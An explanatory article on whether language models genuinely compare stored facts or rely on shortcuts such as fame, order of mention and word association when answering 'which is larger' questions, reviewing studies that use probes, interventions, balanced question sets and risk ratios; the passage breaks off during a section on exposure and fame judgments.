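# How language models answer "which is larger" or "which is older": genuine comparison and its shortcuts

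## What could a language model be doing when it says which of two things is larger?

A comparative question asks which of two named things has more or less of some measurable attribute, such as length, population or age. An example is "Which river is longer, the Rhine or the Irtysh?" The Rhine is about 1,230 km long. The Irtysh, which flows through China, Kazakhstan and Russia, is 4,248 km long, roughly three and a half times as long, but most English readers know the Rhine far better.

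A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can say in a word which of two rivers is longer, but how it arrives at the answer is less obvious. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (Lehmann, Lee and colleagues, 2025) connects this problem to a wider dispute over whether language models build up structured knowledge of the world and use it when a question calls for it, or whether surface patterns in text drive most of their output. Comparative questions make a good test because each has one right answer and requires only trivial reasoning. A researcher can also ask the same model for each river's length separately to find out whether it had the facts it needed, and models' answers often contradict the numbers they give.

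### How a model produces an answer

Developers train a language model to predict an enormous collection of writing, the training text, one token at a time. A token is a small piece of text. A common word such as "river" is usually a single token, while a rarer name such as "Irtysh" may take several. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it assigns a higher probability to the tokens that actually came next. Any information the trained model contains about the length of the Irtysh is there because it helped predict the training text, not because someone entered a table of river lengths.

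Given a question, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The answer probability of "Irtysh" is the probability that the reply names that river. It carries more information than the reply because, if the software always picks the most likely option, a model that gives the Irtysh 51 per cent and one that gives it 99 per cent will print the same word.

The model computes these probabilities from the question in successive stages called layers. *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2024) studies models with 28 or 32 layers. At each layer, the model holds a list of several thousand numbers for each token, called a hidden state. The hidden states together are the model's internal activity. In models of this kind, information flows only forwards through the text, so the hidden state at "Rhine" can reflect the words "Which river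 is longer" but nothing about the Irtysh, which comes later. Any comparison of the two rivers has to happen at the second name or after it.

### Two ways of comparing

The most familiar account is explicit recall. El-Shangiti and colleagues describe it as a possible mechanism for the question "Is Cristiano older than Messi?": the model first recalls the two birth years, then compares them, then selects the matching answer. For the rivers, the model would retrieve something equivalent to 1,230 km for the Rhine and 4,248 km for the Irtysh, and a later step would find the second figure greater and raise the probability of "Irtysh". ("Recall" and "compare" are names for operations on numbers here. They imply nothing about experience.)

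The recalled figures need not be correct. For much of the twentieth century, reference works gave the Rhine's length as 1,320 km, presumably because a German encyclopedia of 1932 had transposed two digits. A model that learned the wrong figure from its training text would still be comparing lengths, and it would still correctly answer that the Irtysh is longer than the Rhine.

The other account needs no figure at all. A person can be sure that an elephant outweighs a pig without being able to give either weight. Something similar is possible in a model if its hidden states contain an attribute direction, a direction along which some attribute increases. Think of each hidden state as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If the points for long rivers lie further along a certain line through that space than the points for short ones, each river has a position on a learned scale of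 length. The model could then answer from the difference between two positions:

$$\text{position} = w \cdot h, \qquad \text{difference} = w \cdot h_{\text{Irtysh}} - w \cdot h_{\text{Rhine}}$$

Here $h$ is a river's hidden state and $w$ is the attribute direction. A positive difference favours the answer "Irtysh". Such a scale might be too coarse to separate the Irtysh from the Lena, which is only 46 km longer by one list, even if it easily separates the Irtysh from the Rhine.

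Explicit recall and reading positions on a scale both count here as genuine comparison, because in each case the model answers from its own information about the attribute for both entities. A stricter definition would require explicit recall of both values. It has some merit, because stated values are easier to check. Anyone can check a stated length against an atlas, and can check whether the model's choice agrees with the two lengths it states. A researcher can find a position on an internal scale only by fitting a formula, and the result may be a blend of length with general size or importance.

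The broader definition is still better, for two reasons. First, a recalled number that the model never writes down is itself a pattern in the hidden states, so it is hard to distinguish from a position. El-Shangiti and colleagues don't distinguish them, and describe a model that reads positions along a direction as extracting the numerical attributes and then using them. Second, suppose a model could rank a thousand rivers correctly by length but could not state any of their lengths. The narrow definition would, oddly, put it in the same class as a model that always picks the river that appeared more often in its training data.

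### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that often agrees with the right answer but doesn't involve comparing the attribute itself. The best-known shortcut is fame, meaning how widely known an entity is. The Rhine is the more famous of the two rivers. It passes Basel, Strasbourg, Cologne and Rotterdam, formed part of the Roman frontier and appears in many histories of the Second World War. A model that favours the better-known river will therefore answer "Rhine", which is wrong.

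Researchers usually measure fame by page views. Lehmann and colleagues use QRank, a ranking of entities built from page-view statistics. A model has no access to those statistics, but its parameters could reflect exposure, which is how often the training text mentions an entity. Page views can stand in for exposure because the two tend to be correlated, but they are different quantities.

Fame can work as a shortcut for judging size because the two are often closely related. As Lehmann and colleagues point out, people remember Mount Everest because it is the tallest peak, and when the question is which of two celebrities has more followers, the follower count is already a measure of fame. A model trained to predict text could learn "the better-known one is bigger" as a workable rule.

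A model may also rely on the words that usually surround a name. If "longest" and "mighty" often appear near a river's name, the model may come to associate that name with length in general, and the association can favour that river whichever river it is compared with. The effect is hard to predict for the Irtysh, because English descriptions call it a tributary, which suggests something minor, but also the longest tributary in the world. The Rhine is described as one of the major rivers of Europe and the second-longest in Central and Western Europe. A model could pick up "longest" from either description without keeping track of what the superlative applied to. The spelling of a name may also affect the answer, since a name that looks Siberian could suggest vast distances.

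Order bias is a tendency to choose the option in a particular position in the question, whichever entity is there. A model that favours the first option answers "Rhine" to the original question and "Irtysh" when the question lists the rivers in reverse order. A model that favours the last option gets the original question right and the reversed one wrong.

Finally, the model might repeat a comparison from its training text. A comparative statement is a training sentence that directly compares two entities, such as "Everest is taller than K2". If the training text contains "The Irtysh is longer than the Rhine", a model could reproduce it without using either river's length. This is quite plausible for famous pairs, but less so for the Rhine and the Irtysh. A ranking of Asian rivers puts the Irtysh fifth but would not include the Rhine, which is in Europe, and few writers have reason to compare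 the two. Lehmann and colleagues assume that most pairs in a large random sample are not directly compared anywhere on the Web, so they treat pure memorization as negligible in their tests.

### Why a correct answer does not tell them apart

An easier question, such as "Which river is longer, the Yangtze or the Vilyuy?", can be answered correctly in several ways. The Yangtze is 6,300 km long and the Vilyuy, in Siberia, is 2,650 km. A model could recall these lengths or compare the rivers' positions on a scale. It could also pick the more famous river, the river named first, or the name it has seen more often near "longest". The Yangtze is the longest river in Asia, so its name has surely appeared near that word many times. All these methods give "the Yangtze", so the answer doesn't show which of them the model used.

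The Rhine and the Irtysh are more informative because they form a conflict pair for fame, meaning that the more famous river is the wrong answer. A model that says "Irtysh" cannot have chosen by fame alone, but it may have favoured the last-named option or associated the Irtysh with the phrase "longest tributary in the world". A model that says "Rhine" may have chosen the more famous river or the first-named one, or it may have genuinely compared the two using a figure for the Irtysh that is far too low.

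Asking the model for its own figures gives partial evidence of how it chose. Lehmann and colleagues compare each answer with two predictions. The first is the river that is longer according to the lengths the model gives when asked for them separately. The second comes from a simple statistical formula that uses only fame, word association and order. They count an answer as numerical reasoning if it matches only the first prediction, and as reliance on superficial cues if it matches only the second. An answer that matches neither remains unexplained. If it matches both, as may well happen for the Yangtze, the classification can't tell whether it came from the lengths or the shortcuts. Even a match with the lengths alone doesn't prove numerical reasoning, since some cue that nobody measured might have produced the same choice.

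Nor is there any reason to expect a single route per model. Training rewards whatever makes the next token more predictable, and a rough sense of length, a bias towards well-known names and a stock of remembered sentences can all do that. One model might use lengths for rivers that its training text described in detail and fall back on fame for the rest. The routes may also add up within a single answer. A schematic way to write this, counting only the two river names as possible replies, is

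$$\log \frac{P(\text{Irtysh})}{P(\text{Rhine})} = a\,\Delta_{\text{length}} + b\,\Delta_{\text{fame}} + c\,\Delta_{\text{words}} + d\,\Delta_{\text{order}}$$

Each $\Delta$ is how far the Irtysh leads the Rhine on one kind of evidence, negative where the Rhine leads, and $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are the weights the model in effect gives these differences. A remembered statement comparing two rivers would add another term for that pair only. Real models need not combine evidence so neatly, but Lehmann and colleagues fit a formula of this general form to predict a model's choices, deliberately leaving out length.

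In an invented example, the length term is +2, the fame term is −1.5, the word term is 0, and being named first adds 1 in a river's favour. With the Rhine first, the sum is −0.5, which gives the Irtysh a probability of about 38 per cent, and the model answers "Rhine". With the Irtysh first, the sum is +1.5 and the probability is about 82 per cent. The answer changes from wrong to right, although the model's information about length and the weight on it stay the same. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from the first answer that the model didn't use length, or from the second that length alone decided the answer.

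### Probes and interventions

The other way to tell the accounts apart is to examine the model's internal activity. The basic tool is the linear probe, a formula that estimates an attribute by multiplying each number in a hidden state by a fixed weight and adding the results. Researchers fit the weights on entities whose true values they know. If the probe also predicts the values of entities not used in the fitting, the hidden states contain information about the attribute, laid out along a line.

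El-Shangiti and colleagues study birth years, death years and latitudes. They give the model a question that compares two people or places and take the hidden state at the last token of each name, the first point at which the model has processed the whole name. They then fit a version of this formula using partial least squares, which looks for a few directions along which the hidden states vary with the attribute.

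A successful probe shows correlation only. The hidden state at "Irtysh" might contain the river's length in perfectly readable form while the answer depends on something else. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers carry out an intervention: they change part of the internal activity during a run and see whether the answer changes. El-Shangiti and colleagues add a push along the direction they have found,

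$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

where $h$ is the hidden state at some layer, $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ sets the size of the push. Their illustration is to shift the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo's birth year from 1985 towards 2020. A model that relies on the direction should then stop answering that he was born before Lionel Messi, who was born in 1987. In the river example one would leave the Rhine alone and push the Irtysh towards the short end of the scale until, if positions decide the matter, "Irtysh" gives way to "Rhine". Since almost any large disturbance can spoil an answer, the experimenters also push in a random direction and check that this changes fewer answers.

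An intervention can show that a model uses its length scale to answer, but not whether a river's position on that scale reflects its length or its fame. Suppose the training text contained little about how long the Irtysh is. The model might place it low on the scale because rivers that people seldom write about tend to be short. Changing that position would still change the answer, just as it would in a model that makes a genuine comparison. To rule out fame as the explanation, a researcher has to show that positions follow true length among rivers that are equally well known.

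## Do models use the numbers they know when they compare?

A model can state the lengths of two rivers correctly and still name the shorter one when asked which is longer. Lehmann and colleagues measured how often this happens, then looked for what determines the answers when the numbers don't. They posted their study in October 2025 and presented it at a computational-linguistics conference in March 2026.

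### The questions and the models

The facts come from Wikidata, a free database that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia. The ten attributes are building height, city population, country population, mountain elevation, river length, stadium capacity, university enrolment, chilli pepper heat, the atomic number of chemical elements and the social-media following of well-known people. For seven of these, the researchers took about 1,000 entities, starting with the most viewed. The other three sets contain 196 countries, 118 elements and 45 peppers.

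To get a mix of near ties and easy pairs, they ranked each set by true value, split the ranking in half and paired every entity with one random partner from each half. They then asked the model about each pair in twelve ways, using three wordings for "which is larger" and three for "which is smaller", each with the entities in both orders. The 118 elements yield 236 pairs and 2,832 questions.

The ten models belong to four families that anyone can download: Llama 3 from Meta, OLMo 2 from the Allen Institute for AI, Qwen3 from Alibaba, and Mistral from Mistral AI. They range from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Each model received an instruction to reply with only a name, and the Qwen3 models ran with their reasoning mode off. Turning it on made their answers more consistent, but not completely so.

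The researchers asked each model for the value of every entity in separate prompts, again using three wordings. They kept the reply with the highest confidence, measured by the probability the model assigned to its words.

### Three measures

Pairwise accuracy is the share of comparative questions that the model answers correctly. Numerical accuracy is the share it would get right by always picking the entity for which it states the larger number. Internal consistency is the share of its answers that agree with those stated numbers.

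A hypothetical model shows how the three can differ. Asked for river lengths one at a time, it gives 1,230 km for the Rhine, 2,650 km for the Vilyuy, 4,200 km for the Lena, 4,250 km for the Irtysh and 6,300 km for the Yangtze. Its only serious mistake is to make the Lena slightly shorter than the Irtysh, when the Lena is slightly longer. It then answers five comparative questions.

| Which is longer? | Truth | Longer by the model's numbers | Model's answer |
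|---|---|---|---|
| Rhine or Irtysh | Irtysh | Irtysh | Rhine |
| Yangtze or Vilyuy | Yangtze | Yangtze | Yangtze |
| Irtysh or Lena | Lena | Irtysh | Lena |
| Rhine or Vilyuy | Vilyuy | Vilyuy | Rhine |
| Yangtze or Rhine | Yangtze | Yangtze | Yangtze |

Three of the five answers are right, so pairwise accuracy is 60 per cent. The numbers give the correct order for four pairs, so numerical accuracy is 80 per cent. The answers match the order given by the numbers on only two pairs, so internal consistency is 40 per cent.

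Consistency should be judged against a baseline because, with two possible answers, a model's answers will sometimes agree with its numbers even if it doesn't use them. Suppose a model answers 60 per cent of pairs correctly, and its numbers independently give the correct answer for 80 per cent. Both will be right on 48 per cent of pairs and both wrong on 8 per cent, so they will agree on 56 per cent. A consistency of 60 or 70 per cent is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds that the model uses its numbers.

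In the study by Lehmann and colleagues, models would have been consistently and substantially more accurate if they had compared their own figures for each pair instead of answering directly. The smallest models answered comparative questions barely better than chance. Larger models answered them more accurately, but their figures did not improve in step. The figures from Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B ranked pairs more accurately than those from some much bigger models. The researchers conclude that larger models compare better for some reason other than more accurate knowledge.

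I would put less weight on that conclusion than on the gap between the two accuracies.

When a reply contained several numbers, the researchers kept the one closest to the truth, because replies sometimes began with something like "In 2023". But this rule uses the right answer to choose among the model's figures, and the model gets no such help on the comparative questions. The researchers also dropped every question for which a model gave no usable answer. Llama3-8B failed to give a number 11 per cent of the time on average, and 48 per cent of the time for its worst attribute. If those failures were mostly on questions it would have answered least accurately, its measured numerical accuracy is too high. Measured by percentage error, larger models tended to come closer to the true values.

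The gap is consistent with findings from work on data systems. *Access Paths for Efficient Ordering with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that asking a model for each value and then sorting the values typically works very well for factual attributes such as athletes' heights or celebrities' birthdays.

### Why the cues need balancing

Fame, order and word association are obvious possible explanations for the remaining answers, but they are hard to separate from the correct answer and from one another. In the study's pairs, the better-known river is the longer one 61 per cent of the time, and the better-known country has more people 68 per cent of the time. The better-known chemical element is the heavier one only 24 per cent of the time, because familiar elements such as hydrogen, carbon and oxygen are light.

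Lehmann and colleagues measured word association, which they call co-occurrence, using word embeddings. These are lists of numbers built so that words with similar contexts have similar lists. For rivers, they averaged the embeddings of five words for high values (longest, largest, broadest, deep, big) and of five for low values (shortest, smallest, shallow, narrow, tiny). They scored each river's name by how close it is to the high group relative to the low group. The 113 km Mystic River scores higher than the 256 km Bega River. The embeddings come from a public resource, so they only approximate the associations that a given model might have learned.

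Comparing raw accuracies could easily mislead. Suppose a hypothetical model always follows its own numbers, which give the right answer for 90 per cent of the pairs in which the better-known river is longer, but for only 70 per cent of conflict pairs, perhaps because the model underestimates the lengths of obscure rivers. Its answers will have the same accuracies. The gap would look like a fame shortcut to a researcher, even though the model compares only lengths.

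To correct for this, the researchers used a balanced subset of the questions. They gave each question four yes-or-no labels: whether the larger entity is better known, whether it comes first, whether its name has the higher word-association score, and whether the model's own numbers rank the pair correctly. For each wording, they took the same number of questions from each of the 16 possible combinations of labels, matching the number in the rarest one. In such a subset, the invented model's numbers are right for half of the pairs where fame agrees with the truth and half of the pairs where it doesn't, so the model would score 50 per cent on both and the false fame effect would disappear.

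Balancing discards a lot of data. It left Qwen3-1.7B with 10,560 of its 21,120 questions about buildings, but OLMo2-1B with only 96 of 4,700 about countries, or one question per combination for each of the six wordings. Qwen3-32B had 90 questions about countries left, which can't be divided into sixteen equal groups, so some combinations were presumably empty. Results for the small sets are therefore fragile, and the averages over all ten attributes are more reliable.

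### How much each cue matters

Lehmann and colleagues express the effect of a cue as a risk ratio, a measure that epidemiologists use to compare, for example, rates of disease in smokers and non-smokers:

$$RR = \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{cue favours the right answer})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{cue favours the wrong answer})}$$

A ratio of 1 means the cue makes no difference. If a model is right on 72 per cent of pairs in which the larger entity is better known and on 60 per cent of conflict pairs, its ratio for fame is 1.2. For order, the researchers report the ratio or its inverse, whichever is above 1, because the favoured position varies between models and wordings.

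| Cue | Risk ratio in the balanced subset |
|---|---|
| Order of mention | strongest shortcut in every model; nearly 2 for Qwen3-1.7B |
| Model's own numbers | grows with size, to about 1.5 in the largest models |
| Fame | about 1.1 to 1.25 |
| Word association | about 1.05 to 1.15 |

In most small and mid-sized models, the order of the items mattered more than whether the model's own numbers were right. Fame and word association had modest effects in models of every size.

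The ratios can't be used to rank models, because they depend on each model's starting percentage. A gain of 12 percentage points gives a ratio of 1.2 from a base of 60 per cent, but 1.15 from a base of 80 per cent.

A model that always picked the better-known entity would get every conflict pair wrong, so its ratio for fame would be infinite. A model that always followed its own stated numbers would also have an infinite ratio for those numbers, since it would be wrong whenever they were. A ratio of 1.5 could mean, for example, 75 per cent accuracy when the stated numbers point to the right answer and 50 per cent when they point to the wrong one. Even the largest models must therefore have often answered correctly when their own stated numbers pointed to the wrong answer.

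The 1.5 also does not measure reliance on numbers alone, because the balanced subset evens out fame, order and word association but not the gap between the true values. When that gap is small, the stated numbers are more likely to put the pair in the wrong order, and the pair is hard to judge by any method. A model that used some other rough sense of size, and never its stated numbers, would therefore also do better on the pairs that those numbers rank correctly.

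Order stands on firmer ground because the researchers set it themselves. Each pair appears both ways round, with the same lengths and the same fame, so a difference between the two versions is an effect of order. Nobody can reassign a river's fame in that way. To gauge how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain a ratio away, Lehmann and colleagues compute an E-value:

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR - 1)}$$

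A fame ratio of 1.1 gives an E-value of 1.43, which means that an unmeasured factor could account for the whole effect if it was associated with both fame and correct answers by a ratio of 1.43 each. That condition is fairly easy to meet, because many things are associated with being well known. The E-value for order in Qwen3-1.7B is higher, at 3.28.

### Predicting answers without the numbers

Cues can reinforce or cancel each other, so Lehmann and colleagues also tested how well they predict a model's choices in combination. They used logistic regression, a standard formula for predicting which of two outcomes will occur:

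$$\log \frac{P(\text{picks first})}{P(\text{picks second})} = b_0 + b_1 x_{\text{fame}} + b_2 x_{\text{words}}$$

Here $x_{\text{fame}}$ is 1 if the first-named entity is the better known and 0 otherwise, and $x_{\text{words}}$ is defined the same way for word association. The constant $b_0$ accounts for any general preference for the first- or second-named entity. The researchers fitted the formula separately for each model, attribute and wording, and tested it on questions left out of the fitting.

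This crude predictor distinguishes only four kinds of pair for a given wording, and it contains no information about the size of either item. It still predicted 59 to 70 per cent of choices on average, depending on the model, and 81 per cent of OLMo2-7B's choices between countries. For the smallest models, it predicted choices better than assuming that the model follows its own numbers. For the larger models, those numbers predicted choices better, though the cues remained competitive.

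This comparison slightly favors the regression, because it is fitted to a model's other choices and can pick up any habit in them, such as naming the last option. Predictions based on the model's numbers are not adjusted for these habits.

Each answer can match the numbers, the regression, both or neither. Most matched at least one, especially in the larger models. This is weak evidence for Lehmann and colleagues' conclusion that models seldom rely on anything else, because there are only two possible answers. Whenever the numbers and the regression disagree, one of them has to match the model's answer, however the model chose it. If they disagree on half the pairs, a model that answered at random would match at least one of them about three times in four.

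The accuracy figures have a similar weakness. When the numbers and the cues disagreed, answers were mostly right if they followed the numbers and mostly wrong if they followed the cues. But an answer that contradicts the numbers is right exactly when the numbers are wrong, so this pattern follows almost automatically as long as the numbers are usually right.

When a model's numbers and the cues point to different answers, random guessing would favour each equally often. In these cases, Llama3-1B and OLMo2-1B followed the cues more often than their numbers, while the larger models leaned towards their numbers. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, which had good numbers but mediocre comparisons, often followed the cues.

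Answers that match both predictions are ambiguous, so the researchers asked those questions again with the names reversed. Reversing the names doesn't change an entity's fame or word associations, so an answer could still match both predictions, and roughly half did in larger models such as OLMo2-32B and Mistral-24B. In about 30 per cent of cases, the model kept its answer although the regression now predicted the other entity, as expected if it had used the numbers. Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo2-7B often changed their answers when the order changed. The 30 per cent share was similar in almost all the models. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that these cases may be easy pairs, with wide gaps between the numbers.

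### Do larger models know when to trust their numbers?

The boldest claim in the study concerns the conditions under which a model follows its numbers. To investigate them, Lehmann and colleagues kept only the answers that matched one prediction and not the other. They then compared the two groups using Cohen's $d$:

$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{numbers}} - \mu_{\text{cues}}}{\sigma}$$

The two $\mu$ terms are a feature's average among answers that followed the numbers and its average among answers that followed the cues, and $\sigma$ is the typical spread within a group. A $d$ of 0.5 means the averages are half a standard deviation apart.

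The value of $d$ for the gap between a model's two stated numbers, measured on a logarithmic scale, rose from about 0.04 in the 1-billion-parameter models to about 0.79 at 32 billion. The large models followed their numbers mainly when those numbers were far apart, while the size of the gap made almost no difference in the smallest models.

Answers also tended to follow the cues when the stated values had large percentage errors or varied between the three wordings, as they would if a model gave 500, 1,000 and 1,500 km for the same river. This tendency was again clearest in the largest models. Lehmann and colleagues infer that larger models use their numbers where these are reliable and rely on cues elsewhere. They describe this as a "meta-cognitive capability", meaning some ability to assess one's own knowledge.

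A simpler explanation fits the same results. Suppose a model always adds up evidence from length and fame. Length contributes twice the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two lengths, and fame subtracts a fixed 1.5 from the less famous river's total. For the Irtysh against the Rhine, length contributes about 2.5 and the sum is +1.0, so the model picks the Irtysh, which is longer. For an obscure river only 1 per cent longer than the Rhine, length contributes 0.02, so fame decides the answer and the model picks the Rhine. The model uses the same weights in both cases, without switching strategy or assessing anything.

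Unreliable knowledge could work the same way, if imprecise knowledge of a river's length adds little to the sum in either direction. On this account, larger models differ from small ones because length carries more weight in the sum. The outputs that Lehmann and colleagues collected are consistent with both this account and a real choice between strategies.

### Stated numbers and the numbers a model uses

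All these analyses assume that the number a model states is the number it would use in a comparison. For cities, the number prompts ask for the population including the metropolitan area, while the comparison prompts ask only which city has the larger population. Some cities have small official boundaries and huge suburbs, so a model could answer both kinds of prompt correctly and still count as inconsistent.

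A model's answers can also fail to reflect information in its internal activity. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked models to choose the larger of two numbers written in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. Seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were right 50 to 70 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained a probe, a linear yes-or-no classifier, on the hidden state at the end of the prompt. It identified the larger number more than 90 per cent of the time in every model. Among the models that Lehmann and colleagues also tested, Qwen3-8B scored 70 per cent in its answers and 99 per cent with the probe, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 55 and 95 per cent.

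Yuchi and colleagues used numbers given in the prompt, not remembered facts about rivers, and did not test whether the models used the information that the probe found. Still, their result leaves open that a model might rank two rivers correctly in its hidden states but name the wrong one, or represent their lengths fairly well but state poor figures. The models in their study compared numbers in matching notation without error, so Lehmann's models should have been able to pick the larger of two plain lengths. The trouble more likely lies in retrieving the lengths or in using them to choose an answer.

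Wikipedia page views, used as a measure of fame, only approximate how often an entity appears in a model's training text. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) checked how well the two match for OLMo 3, whose developers publish its training text. The study counted mentions of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products in 7.4 trillion tokens. Across all of these, the rankings by mentions and by page views had an average correlation of 0.76, where 1 would mean identical order. Among the least-mentioned entities of each type, the correlation was only 0.10.

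Some of that drop is unavoidable, because correlations weaken when the range narrows. Lehmann and colleagues also started from the most-viewed entities, which should limit the problem, although the thousandth most-viewed river is not well known. For pairs of obscure entities, balancing by page views may leave exposure largely uncontrolled. The labels also record only which entity is better known, not by how much, so a hundredfold difference in page views counts the same as a tiny one.

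Changing a model's information about one entity would be the most direct check, but Lehmann and colleagues leave it to later work.

### Newer models

The ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and even the 32-billion-parameter ones are far behind the frontier models of late 2026. No one seems to have published a direct replication on frontier models. The closest later test concerns dates. In *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for the year of each of a large set of twentieth-century events, discarded the events it got wrong, and then asked it to put the rest in order. Since the model had dated all the remaining events correctly, any mistake in the order contradicted the years it had given.

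GPT-4.1 ordered two events correctly in all 20 trials, far better than the small open models did on comparative questions. With so few trials, however, its true error rate could be up to about 14 per cent. With five events, it got the whole list right only 45 per cent of the time, although about 94 per cent of the pairs within the lists were in the right order (an average Kendall's tau of 0.88). With 100 events, 83 per cent of the pairs were in the right order. Sorting a long list also requires keeping track of many items, so these errors may not come from the comparisons themselves. GPT-5 made no ordering errors at medium or high reasoning effort.

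Evidence on the shortcuts in newer models comes from multiple-choice tests, which don't ask models to compare an attribute. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports a persistent bias towards popular options in GPT-4o, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the Qwen2.5 family, accuracy improved between 0.5 billion and 32 billion parameters, but the bias did not diminish. By contrast, *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the influence of an option's position in the list shrinks considerably as models grow. If both patterns hold for comparative questions, popularity may be a more persistent shortcut than order, even though order was the stronger one in every model that Lehmann and colleagues tested.

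## How can fame or a name stand in for size or age?

People also use fame to judge size. In *Models of Ecological Rationality* (2002), the psychologists Goldstein and Gigerenzer described the recognition heuristic, a rule for deciding which of two things ranks higher on some scale. A person who recognises only one of the two chooses that one. For example, an American tourist who has heard of Heidelberg but not Erlangen would guess that Heidelberg has more museums, and she would be right.

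The best-known test of the rule is to judge which of two cities has more people. Recognition helps because big cities come up more often in news and conversation. It would help little in guessing which city is further north.

A person who recognises fewer cities can sometimes judge which of two is larger more accurately. Suppose there are 100 cities. When a person recognises only one of a pair, it is the larger one 80 per cent of the time, and when they recognise both, other knowledge gives the right answer 60 per cent of the time. Someone who recognises all 100 cities can never use recognition to choose between them, and so scores 60 per cent. Someone who recognises 50 can use it on about half of all pairs and scores about 68 per cent, even though they have to guess when they recognise neither city.

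Goldstein and Gigerenzer also made a stronger claim, that when a person recognises only one of the cities, nothing else they know about it can reverse their decision to choose it. The rule doesn't apply to people who can work out the answer from the populations. In the early experiments, according to *The Simple Life*, about 90 per cent of choices fitted the rule. But Oppenheimer (2003) pointed out that most people who recognise Berlin also know that it is one of the largest cities in Germany. Almost any theory of judgment therefore predicts that they will choose it.

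To separate recognition from knowledge, Oppenheimer asked people to compare the size of a small local city with that of one he had made up. Most chose the made-up city as the larger. Most also chose it when the real city was famous for something other than its size, such as Chernobyl. Richter and Spaeth, in *Recognition is used as one cue among others*, found that knowledge partly offset recognition, including in the city-size task. In an experiment on airlines, the effects of recognition and knowledge added up, and people took longer to decide when the two conflicted.

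*The recognition heuristic* (Goldstein, 2023), a review first published in 2011, distinguishes recognising something from evaluating whether to rely on that recognition. On this view, Oppenheimer's subjects recognised the local city but had good reason to disregard their recognition. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the rule harder to test, because choosing the unrecognised city no longer counts as evidence against the rule.

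Lehmann and colleagues propose that larger models' answers come from a choice between strategies, which resembles the evaluation step. The other explanation, a fixed weighted sum of length and fame, resembles Richter and Spaeth's additive account.

Oppenheimer's test would also work on a model. The Rubicon, which Julius Caesar crossed in 49 BC, is famous but only about 80 km long. A model that relied only on fame would call it longer than a river with an invented name, while one that used information about the Rubicon's length would probably choose the invented river.

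### How good a guide is fame?

A model's training text probably mentions almost every river in an atlas, so few real names are completely new to it. The useful cue is therefore which of two rivers is better known. How often that cue gives the right answer depends on $r$, the correlation between fame and the attribute. If the two are jointly normal, meaning that a plot of one against the other is a two-dimensional bell curve, then

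$$P(\text{the better-known entity has the larger value}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

To see why, pick two entities at random. Let $x$ be the difference in their fame and $y$ the difference in their values, both scaled to the same spread. These differences also have correlation $r$, so

$$y = r\,x + \sqrt{1-r^2}\;z$$

where $z$ is independent of $x$ and has the same spread. A plot of $x$ against $z$ is a round cloud in which every direction from the centre is equally likely. The line $x = 0$ and the line $y = 0$ both run through the centre, at an angle of $\arccos r$ to each other. Fame gives the wrong answer when $x$ and $y$ have opposite signs, which happens in two opposite wedges between the lines. Together the wedges take up a share $\arccos(r)/\pi$ of the circle, and the formula gives the remaining share.

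With a correlation of 0.6, choosing the better-known entity is right about 70 per cent of the time. With a correlation of 0.9, it is still wrong about one time in seven. The assumption of normality is less restrictive than it looks, because only the order matters. River lengths don't follow a bell curve, but their logarithms may come closer to one, and taking logarithms doesn't change which river is longer.

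Lehmann and colleagues report how often the better-known entity in their pairs has the larger value. One can use the formula in reverse to calculate the correlation that would produce each share they report.

| Attribute | Better-known entity has the larger value | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Country population | 68% | 0.54 |
| Stadium capacity | 65% | 0.45 |
| City population | 63% | 0.40 |
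| River length, university enrolment, pepper heat | 61% | 0.34 |
| Social-media following | 58% | 0.25 |
| Mountain elevation | 56% | 0.19 |
| Building height | 50% | 0 |
| Atomic number | 24% | −0.73 |

The figure for social-media following is surprisingly low, since a follower count itself seems to measure fame. One reason may be that the sample contains only about 1,000 of the most-viewed people, all of them famous. Fame would predict follower counts much better in a comparison between a film star and a village doctor. The same goes for mountains. People often read about a building for its history, whatever its height. The Red Fort in Delhi is 33 m tall, while the far less famous Colonius, a telecommunications tower in Cologne, is 266 m.

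Fame could easily suggest either greater or lesser age. There is more text online about living actors than about medieval bishops, which would make fame a sign of youth. But buildings can become famous because they are very old.

These shares affect how to read Lehmann and colleagues' regression, which predicts a model's choices from fame, word association and order. For chemical elements, it predicted 72 to 75 per cent of choices in the models with 8 billion parameters or more. A model that knew every atomic number and ignored fame would be about as predictable, because the less famous element is the heavier one 76 per cent of the time. For buildings, fame doesn't indicate which is taller, so it could hardly predict the choices of a perfectly accurate model. Yet the regression predicted 73 per cent of Mistral-7B's choices between buildings and 71 per cent of OLMo2-7B's. The cues, or something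 closely tied to them, probably influenced those answers, although order alone might explain much of the result.

Fame could affect an answer in two ways. A model with little information about an obscure river might estimate a short length for it, then properly compare that estimate with its estimate for the other river. Or fame might directly make the model more likely to answer with a river's name, whatever length it would state for that river. Lehmann and colleagues balanced their questions by whether the model's stated numbers ranked the pair correctly, so the modest effect of fame that remained is mostly direct. Fame's total influence could be larger, because fame may also affect the stated numbers. Fame can also make accuracy rise with the gap in length, as a genuine comparison would, if very long rivers tend to be much more famous than short ones.

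### Exposure and judgments of fame

Mozafari and colleagues counted mentions of 2,000 entities in the training text of OLMo 3. They also asked two OLMo models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, how popular those entities are. In one set of prompts, the model rated each entity from 0 to 1,000. In another, it saw two entities, chose the more popular one and briefly justified its choice. The researchers asked each question three times, then averaged the ratings and took the majority answer for each pair.

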